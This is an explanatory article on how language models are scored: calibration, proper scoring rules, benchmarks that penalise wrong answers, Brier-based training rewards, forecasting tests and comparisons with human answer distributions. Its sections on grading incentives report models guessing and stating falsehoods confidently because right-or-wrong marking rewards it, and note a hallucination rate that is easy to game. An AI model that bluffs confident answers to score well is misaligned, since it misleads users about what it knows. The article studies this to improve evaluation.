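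Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and a, its average is p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q. Claiming 100% therefore minimizes the average penalty whenever A is more likely than not. The same linearity makes a single fixed answer optimal under pass@1.

Accuracy ignores everything except which answer has the highest probability. The table shows average scores when A is right 60% of the time.

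| Stated probability of A | Accuracy | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.689 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.392 | 1.848 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.400 | infinite |

Validation perplexity is e raised to the power of the logarithmic score. A score of 0.673 gives a perplexity of 1.96, the figure in the mathematics section for a model that samples 60/40.

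### Calibration and what it leaves out

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

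| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |

The error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 11 points, or 0.11. Some testers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps and raises the error here to 13 points.

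This model got 59 of 100 answers right. If it had stated 59% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. The Brier score is worse for a model that always says 59% (0.242) than for the model in the table (0.204), even though the first is perfectly calibrated. With grouped answers like these, the Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy (0.017 in the table) plus the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) within each group (0.187). The second part is small only if the model separates the answers that are nearly always right from those that are nearly always wrong.

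In a more extreme case from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a program that assigns the same probability to every possible text passes the paper's basic calibration test, even though it contains no information about language.

### How well calibrated are released models?

The best-known evidence that training damages calibration is a pair of plots for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often each was right. Afterwards the match was worse. The good match before reinforcement learning is expected, because the first stage of training minimises the logarithmic score on text.

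GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current tests mostly grade the confidence a model states in words. Humanity's Last Exam, described in a 2025 paper of the same name by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written mostly by professors and researchers. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. Scale Labs' leaderboard of the same name ranks models by accuracy and also lists the squared version of calibration error. The model names in this selection come from an encyclopedia entry, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, that uses Scale's data from May 2026. The last column is a calculation for comparison.

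| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points | Approximate error if it had always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |

When the exam came out in early 2025, every model tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. Much of the fall in calibration error since then follows from higher accuracy alone. A model that claims 90% confidence on every question has an error of 82 points if it gets 8% right and 44 points if it gets 46% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 51 points is about what it would have got by claiming 97% confidence on every question.

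The second-placed model is level with Gemini on accuracy, but its calibration error is less than half as large. Good calibration on very hard questions is evidently possible, but it does not improve a model's place in the ranking.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests don't require models to state their confidence. Kalai and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Guessing therefore scores better than admitting ignorance at any confidence above zero, and a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know.

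"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some credit, though its rubric may still mark "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. The paper concludes that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests reward the opposite behaviour.

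Their remedy is to change the main tests by deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the prompt. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. An answer that is right with probability p is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a deduction of 1 point, and 90% means 9. (For 75%, the 2025 text gives a deduction of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams have long used similar deductions.

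Stating the deduction is the newer part of the proposal. If the deduction is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one each suit some purposes, and their ranking depends on which deduction the testers chose. Stating it means one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers to match the instructions.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the prompt stated how answers would be marked, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, because it could guess when wrong answers carried no penalty.

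They also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

This check depends on a model's guesses varying between samples. In the 2025 paper, an open model gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, a sign that the dates were guesses. A copy whose outputs had collapsed to one answer would give the same wrong date each time and pass the check. A narrow output distribution can therefore hide the evidence that a factual answer is a guess.

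### Rankings with a penalty for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis built a benchmark on this principle. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models, without web search, and told them that declining to answer was better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right.

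The penalty for wrong answers changed which model ranked first. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three models scored above zero.

| Results from | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
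| Launch, November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| November 2026, revised questions | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

The April figures come from an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and the November 2026 figures come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. In November, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, which would put it well behind Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy.

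A model with high accuracy can still rank first when the penalty for wrong answers is mild. *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, in The Decoder, reported that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the launch with a net score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. These figures imply that it got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would have scored about −69, behind Claude 4.1 Opus at about −58. Both models might have answered differently if told of the higher penalty, which is the argument for stating it.

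A penalty for wrong answers can also reward declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36, though none of the models attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate is easier to game. Artificial Analysis's September 2026 leaderboard listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

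None of this makes the score favour variety, because it is still linear in the output distribution. The best strategy is to give the most probable answer if it clears the threshold and to decline otherwise. Penalties could even increase pressure towards uniformity. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer who cares only about reducing invalid statements may accept a model that leaves out some valid ones.

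### A Brier term in the training reward

If testers can grade confidence, developers can also train on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, altered the right-or-wrong reward used in RLVR. Their model also states a confidence q, and the reward becomes

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

For an answer that is right with probability p, the proof above gives an average reward of

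p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to state is therefore p, which gives an average reward of p². This reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so stating confidence honestly does not reduce accuracy.

The logarithmic score would not work here. If the model stated its confidence accurately, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.673 on average, slightly less than zero. The model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns exactly zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook that still presents the 2025 reward in this form, explains that the Brier score prevents this because it is bounded. The weight on the Brier score also matters, because if it were doubled, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.4 − 0.48, again less than a deliberately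 wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error | Brier score |
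|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by only about one point. On mathematics problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9%.

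After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence carried almost no information. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty has a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37, which match the figures in the table. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, and it did on six of the seven datasets. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell because the model was right more often and stayed just as confident.

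The gain in useful information is smaller than the drop in calibration error to 0.03 suggests. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, and the trained model scored 0.21. Its stated confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, but not very reliably. On questions unlike those it was trained on, its calibration error was still 0.21, and it sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

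A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07. In mathematics, it matched the new method on calibration and had a slightly better Brier score. But it requires running a second large model, and after training on HotpotQA it did worse on the other sets. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

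### Forecasting tests

Questions about the future suit probability scoring well, because nobody can look up the answers and the forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which models give probabilities for questions taken from prediction markets or generated from public data series. The benchmark compares the models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A forecaster who always answered 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25.

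In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's later report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.117 and Grok 4.20, run a year after that model's release, at 0.102. The scores are adjusted for question difficulty because the humans and the newest models answered none of the same questions.

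The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically level with the superforecasters. But the institute extrapolates from human figures that date from 2024.

A tournament with live opponents gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be significant. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The leading systems are mostly specialised, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind them.

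These tests show that model developers can compete on a strictly proper score and improve quickly under it. They also show that a forecast can score well without adding new information. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 forecasters did worse than that price and that none clearly beat it. Copying the price would therefore have been an excellent strategy.

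### Accurate probabilities and uniform answers

A strictly proper score encourages this kind of agreement. Only one stated probability gives a forecaster the best expected score, so ideal forecasters with the same evidence all state the same number. This is appropriate when they are forecasting rain or an election result.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make written answers more varied, because a model's stated confidence is separate from its output distribution. If a model always answers A with 60% confidence, and A is right 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect and it has the best possible Brier score for that answer, yet it never writes B. Damani and colleagues' reward doesn't discourage this. If B is right the other 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, a difference of 0.20. Under the ordinary reward the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so training favours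 A by the same amount.

A proper score does penalise collapse when it is applied to the output distribution itself, as in validation perplexity. But a model that samples answers in proportion to their probability also gives wrong answers more often when it is less certain. Kalai and colleagues accept that, for facts, a model that avoids errors by declining to answer can't be calibrated in this sense. On a factual question, one answer with an accurate confidence is more useful than answers sampled in proportion to their probability.

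A request for a metaphor has no single correct answer, so a model's confidence that its answer is correct has no clear meaning. A developer could instead ask the model for probabilities over all the answers it might give. Damani and colleagues say that a complete distribution is sometimes more useful than a single answer and its confidence, but that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical when there are very many. There are far more possible metaphors about time than possible answers to an exam question.

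## Comparisons with how people's answers are distributed

Most opinion survey questions offer only a few options, so listing every possible answer is practical. Survey researchers also know how often people chose each option, so a tester can compare those shares with the model's output distribution. This comparison penalises a model that always gives the most popular answer, unless everyone surveyed chose it.

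### Measuring the distance

Let P(y) be the share of people who choose answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the model gives it. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make the model's distribution of answers match people's. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model never gives an answer that anyone chose.

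The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log(Q(y) / M(y)).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, the measure developers use to penalise drift in training. The KL divergence from people to a model is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that people choose. Comparing each distribution with the average of the two avoids this, because the average is above zero wherever either distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1. Many studies report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

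Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, give an example with three options. People choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is ½(0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average distribution is 70%, 25% and 5%, so the two sums are

0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.036, and 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.25) = 0.079,

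and half their total is 0.057. The table adds three other models for comparison.

| Model's probabilities | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.24 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.30 | 0.169 | 0.41 |

The model in the third row never gives an answer that one person in ten chose, yet it has the same total variation distance as the model in the second row, which gives all three answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence differs between the two models, but 0.057 is still small, and an average over hundreds of questions would hide the omission. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing and rare answers separately. They also ask researchers to state which quantity and which logarithm they use. With natural logarithms, the 0.41 in the last row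 becomes 0.34.

A model can also match the answers of a whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups still predicts 50% overall, so its distance for the whole population is zero, although it is wrong by 0.6 about each group.

Testers have to compare the model with people's pooled answers, because averaging its distance from each person would favour collapse onto a single answer, as pass@1 does. The distance between the model and a person who chose y is 1 − Q(y), where Q(y) is the probability the model gives to y, so the average is linear in the model's probabilities.

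Small distances may also be noise. Even a model that matched these shares perfectly would appear about 0.05 away, on average, if testers estimated its probabilities from 100 answers. The human figures are also uncertain, since a 10% share in a random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

### Whose distribution, and when to match it

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model that meets this goal distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people, meaning that for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each answer as that group is. They recommend this goal for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before paying respondents. For other uses they describe different goals, such as a single response that covers all the reasonable views (Overton pluralism) or a model that adopts a particular perspective on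 request (steerable pluralism).

Matching a model's answers to the distribution of people's answers has limits. Someone has to choose the population, and it isn't obvious whose answers a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT should match. A model that matches the distribution will also give harmful answers as often as people do, unless its developer first restricts it to reasonable ones. For many open-ended questions, there is no data on how often people give each answer. Randomness is also unwelcome when a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled.

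Even when the population is the right one and none of its answers are harmful, a model that gives answers in the same proportions as that population may serve individual users badly, as on the 60/40 prompt. Matching the population's distribution makes more sense when someone will pool the answers, as in a simulated survey.

### Opinion polls as a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early large test of this kind built from American opinion polls. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief (2023), it has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, and the researchers put them to nine models. The models' opinions differed from those of US demographic groups by about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought it closer to that group's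 views, but Santurkar and colleagues describe the improvements as modest.

They used the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options. If the three options above were "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", moving a tenth of the probability from "disagree" to "neutral" would give a distance of 0.1. Moving it to "agree" would give 0.2, although the total variation distance would be 0.1 in both cases.

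In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied the same approach to seven open reward models. Each model scored every option, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. On one dataset, agreement with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of groups by how closely the models matched them was fairly consistent, and the closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

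The agreement scores partly depend on how widely each reward model spreads its scores. Doubling all of a model's scores would leave its ranking of the options unchanged but make the probabilities more lopsided. Even if a reward model matches people's answers well, a language model trained on its rewards may not, because training with a weak drift penalty exaggerates the most rewarded opinion.

Newer tests cover more countries. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested four open models on 28,763 question–country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. When they prompted each model only with the country, its average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was between 0.32 and 0.42. Their method simulates several views within each of many demographic groups and averages the results, which reduced the distance to between 0.27 and 0.29. Weighting every group equally worked slightly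 better than weighting the groups by their estimated size. If the simulated groups were accurate, the true sizes should work best, so some of the gain may come simply from spreading the probability more widely.

### Post-training and disagreement

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions include political opinions, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. The score measures how much closer a model comes to people's answers than an even guess, which gives every option the same probability:

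S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even guess)).

On the three-option question, the even guess is 0.37 away from people's answers. Under this formula, the model that omits the third answer scores 73, and the model that always gives the first answer scores 18. The formula fails when people split evenly, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset instead.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning that a guess spread evenly across the options would have been closer to the distribution of people's answers. These models are now several generations old. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning made little difference. The best models often did worse than an even guess on questions about manipulative attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and humour.

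Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers, scaled to be 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The improvement shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, the base models did better. On this scale, the 70/20/10 question has an entropy of 0.73 and a 60/40 split has 0.97.

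The models in this comparison differ in how they were questioned as well as in how they were trained. For base models, the researchers measured the probability of each option. They asked the tuned models to write down percentages, because those models did much worse when the researchers used option probabilities. The result therefore shows how well a tuned model can report disagreement, not how varied its answers are when users ask it a question. Using the tuned models' option probabilities would probably have shown a larger loss on divisive questions.

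Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning lowered the average score by 1.7 points by narrowing the predicted distributions, but raised it by 6.5 points in other ways. The gain probably came from tuned models following instructions better. A Llama model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments avoided much of the narrowing, but scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. A model with a wide distribution can still score poorly if it is bad at predicting which answers people choose.

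### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, July 2026) examines the difference between reporting a distribution and answering in proportion to it. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, and repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. It gave the same number in 94.3% of the calls, while a fair draw would give each number about 20% of the time. No number is a better answer than another here, so choosing the best answer can't explain the repetition.

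The results were no better for other distributions. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. With the percentages reversed, it answered B all 200 times. But its results were almost right when the researchers asked for the probabilities or for a list of 20 draws in one response. Over five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target distribution was 0.03 for both methods, compared with 0.52 when they asked for one answer at a time.

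Raising the temperature can't repair this. Under the 70/30 instruction, the model's odds of A over B were about 2.5 million to one, or e to the power of 14.75. A temperature of T changes the odds to e^(14.75/T), so getting 7 to 3 would take

T = 14.75 / ln(7 / 3) ≈ 17.

The highest temperature OpenAI allows is 2.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the paper's title is too strong for some newer ones. On the same request for a number from 1 to 5, the most common answer made up 46% of GPT-5.4's responses, 61% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 86% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number every time. None of them came close to the 20% expected from uniform draws, though all were accurate when they wrote a list of draws.

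The failure affects "silicon sampling", in which researchers use models in place of survey respondents. They typically ask the model to answer as an imaginary person described in the prompt, and repeat this with many personas. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions, using 100 personas for each. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When they instead asked for the percentage of people giving each answer in a single request, the distance fell to 0.22.

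In a check with 50 repeated calls, 57% of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer every time. Each persona consisted of only six traits, such as age, race and income, and people who share those traits still disagree with each other, although any one of them might well be just as consistent. Drawing the personas from the survey's actual respondents didn't help. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the distance to 0.36, so this is a partial remedy for simulations that need a separate answer from each person.

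This study also gives some of the stage-by-stage evidence that comparisons of finished commercial models lack. OLMo-2's developers released a saved version after each stage of training, and the average distance from the requested distribution grew every time:

| Version of OLMo-2 | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| After DPO | 0.41 |
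| After RLVR | 0.44 |

The base models saw three worked examples and the tuned models didn't, so Jang and colleagues ran a further test with the same prompt throughout. They took the change that instruction tuning makes to a base model's parameters and added it to the base model in steps, from 0% to 125% of the change. The distance rose from start to finish in both model families they tried, so instruction tuning itself makes sampling worse. The experiment doesn't show how much each stage would contribute alone, since every stage builds on the one before. It also covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

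An older paper, *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024), reports a contrary result. GPT-3.5 judged whether texts were abusive or offensive, and its answers matched the human annotators' better when it was asked yes or no ten times than when it was asked directly for percentages. On posts about Brexit, for example, the total variation distance was 0.13 with repeated sampling at a medium temperature and 0.36 with the direct request.

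The annotators agreed completely on 69% of the Brexit posts, and a model should give the same answer every time on such posts. Sampling at a temperature near zero, where the model's answers hardly vary, did equally well on them. The study is small, with 101 texts per dataset and two to eight annotators per text, but it fits the pattern in *SimBench*, since a narrow output distribution does little harm on questions where people agree.

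### Verbalized sampling

If a model can describe a distribution but not sample from it, a program can do the sampling. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, works this way. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. A program then picks one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. The method needs no training and no access to the model's parameters.

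Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. On the OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.23 between the method's answer distribution and people's, which was not significantly different from the distance when they asked the model for percentages.

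When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten lists of 20 draws, the items came in almost the same order in every list, and the coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model was constructing lists with the right proportions rather than drawing items at random. If it writes lists of jokes in the same way, thirty pupils who use verbalized sampling separately will pick from much the same five jokes. That is still better than thirty copies of one joke, but the length of the list limits the variety.

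It also takes more computation, because the model has to write several answers for each one the user reads. This matters little for jokes but a lot for long reports. The probabilities may also be wrong. Testers can check them against a survey where one exists, or grade them with a proper scoring rule if the question has a right answer, but neither method works for jokes.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from requesting many answers at once, rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request achieved 92.8% coverage, and adding probabilities to the same prompt reduced this to 87.2%. The original verbalized sampling prompt achieved 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, adding probabilities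 raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the method reduced the typical error in matching a target distribution by only 12% on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Raising the temperature helped even less, and telling the model to sample at random increased the error. Zhang and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, so this result may not apply to the models most people use. *Sample What You Say* instead trains a model to sample from the distributions it states, which would remove the need for a list.

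### Models that vary too much

Every measure in this section also penalises too much variety. If 95% of people agree, a model that spreads its answers evenly over three options is further from the human distribution than one that always gives the popular answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) looked for both too little and too much variety in four small Gemma and Qwen models.

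Researchers have compared the variety of a model's survey answers with that of people's by dividing the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. The model's chance is ΣQ(y)², where Q(y) is the probability that it gives answer y. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied, which they call over-dispersion. On the three-option question, where people's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, two people agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. A model that always gives one answer has a ratio of 1.85, and a model that spreads its answers evenly has a ratio of 0.62.

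On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started with the median ratio closest to 1. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of correct human solutions. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four.

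Some of the extra variety in the models' code may be worthless. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so different mistakes would count as variety. The smallest Llama model had the same issue on NoveltyBench.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. After about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on correct human programs also moved all four models' ratios closer to 1, whether they had started above or below it. On one survey, though, a small amount of training pushed Qwen3.5-2B's ratio up to 2.2 before more data brought it down.

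They also prove why enough data should work. If P is the human distribution and Q the model's, the gap between their chances of a repeated answer is at most

√(Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))).

The sum is the KL divergence from people to the model. Supervised fine-tuning on a representative set of human answers reduces it. If it falls to 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most ten percentage points.

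Supervised fine-tuning can preserve variety if the examples contain it and the model doesn't overfit them. The survey models learned from many people's answers to the same questions, and the researchers stopped training them early to avoid overfitting. Dang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning narrowed a model's solutions, but they made ten passes over a set of mathematics problems.

A model can have a ratio of 1 without matching people. One that gave the three answers 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, the reverse of the human proportions, would have a ratio of exactly 1 but a total variation distance of 0.6. Matching people is also harder on new questions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on some of the survey questions and tested them on others. Compared with direct prompting, the Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.33 to 0.22 for a Mistral model but rose from 0.39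 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The other two models improved less than Mistral.

### Use in public rankings

Neither Arena's leaderboard nor Artificial Analysis's index uses these comparisons. A team at Anthropic created GlobalOpinionQA in 2023, and Amazon scientists ran the tests in *Demographic Pluralism*, but it is unclear how much weight developers give such research when they choose which version of a model to release.

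*SimBench* offers some evidence on whether the usual rankings could replace such a test. Across eight models, its scores correlated at 0.71 with Arena ratings and 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam. With so few models, the true correlation with Arena could be anywhere from about zero to 0.94. Even a strong correlation would be little evidence about repetition, because *SimBench* grades the percentages a tuned model writes down.

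## Trials of coverage and diversity measures

Surveys show how people's answers to opinion questions divide, but no comparable figures exist for most proofs, programs or stories. Coverage measures don't need such figures because they score a set of the model's own answers. The most widely used is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. It has been tested hardest in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning makes models more capable or only more consistent.

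### Base models overtake at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by RLVR, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, with the models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

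Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's didn't close the gap. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise the score at every number of attempts.

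A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. If a question has 30 possible answers, a program that guesses at random has a 3% chance of being right on its first attempt, 66% within 32 attempts and 99% within 128. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has only a 12% chance of finding the right one within 128 attempts, but 64% within 1,024.

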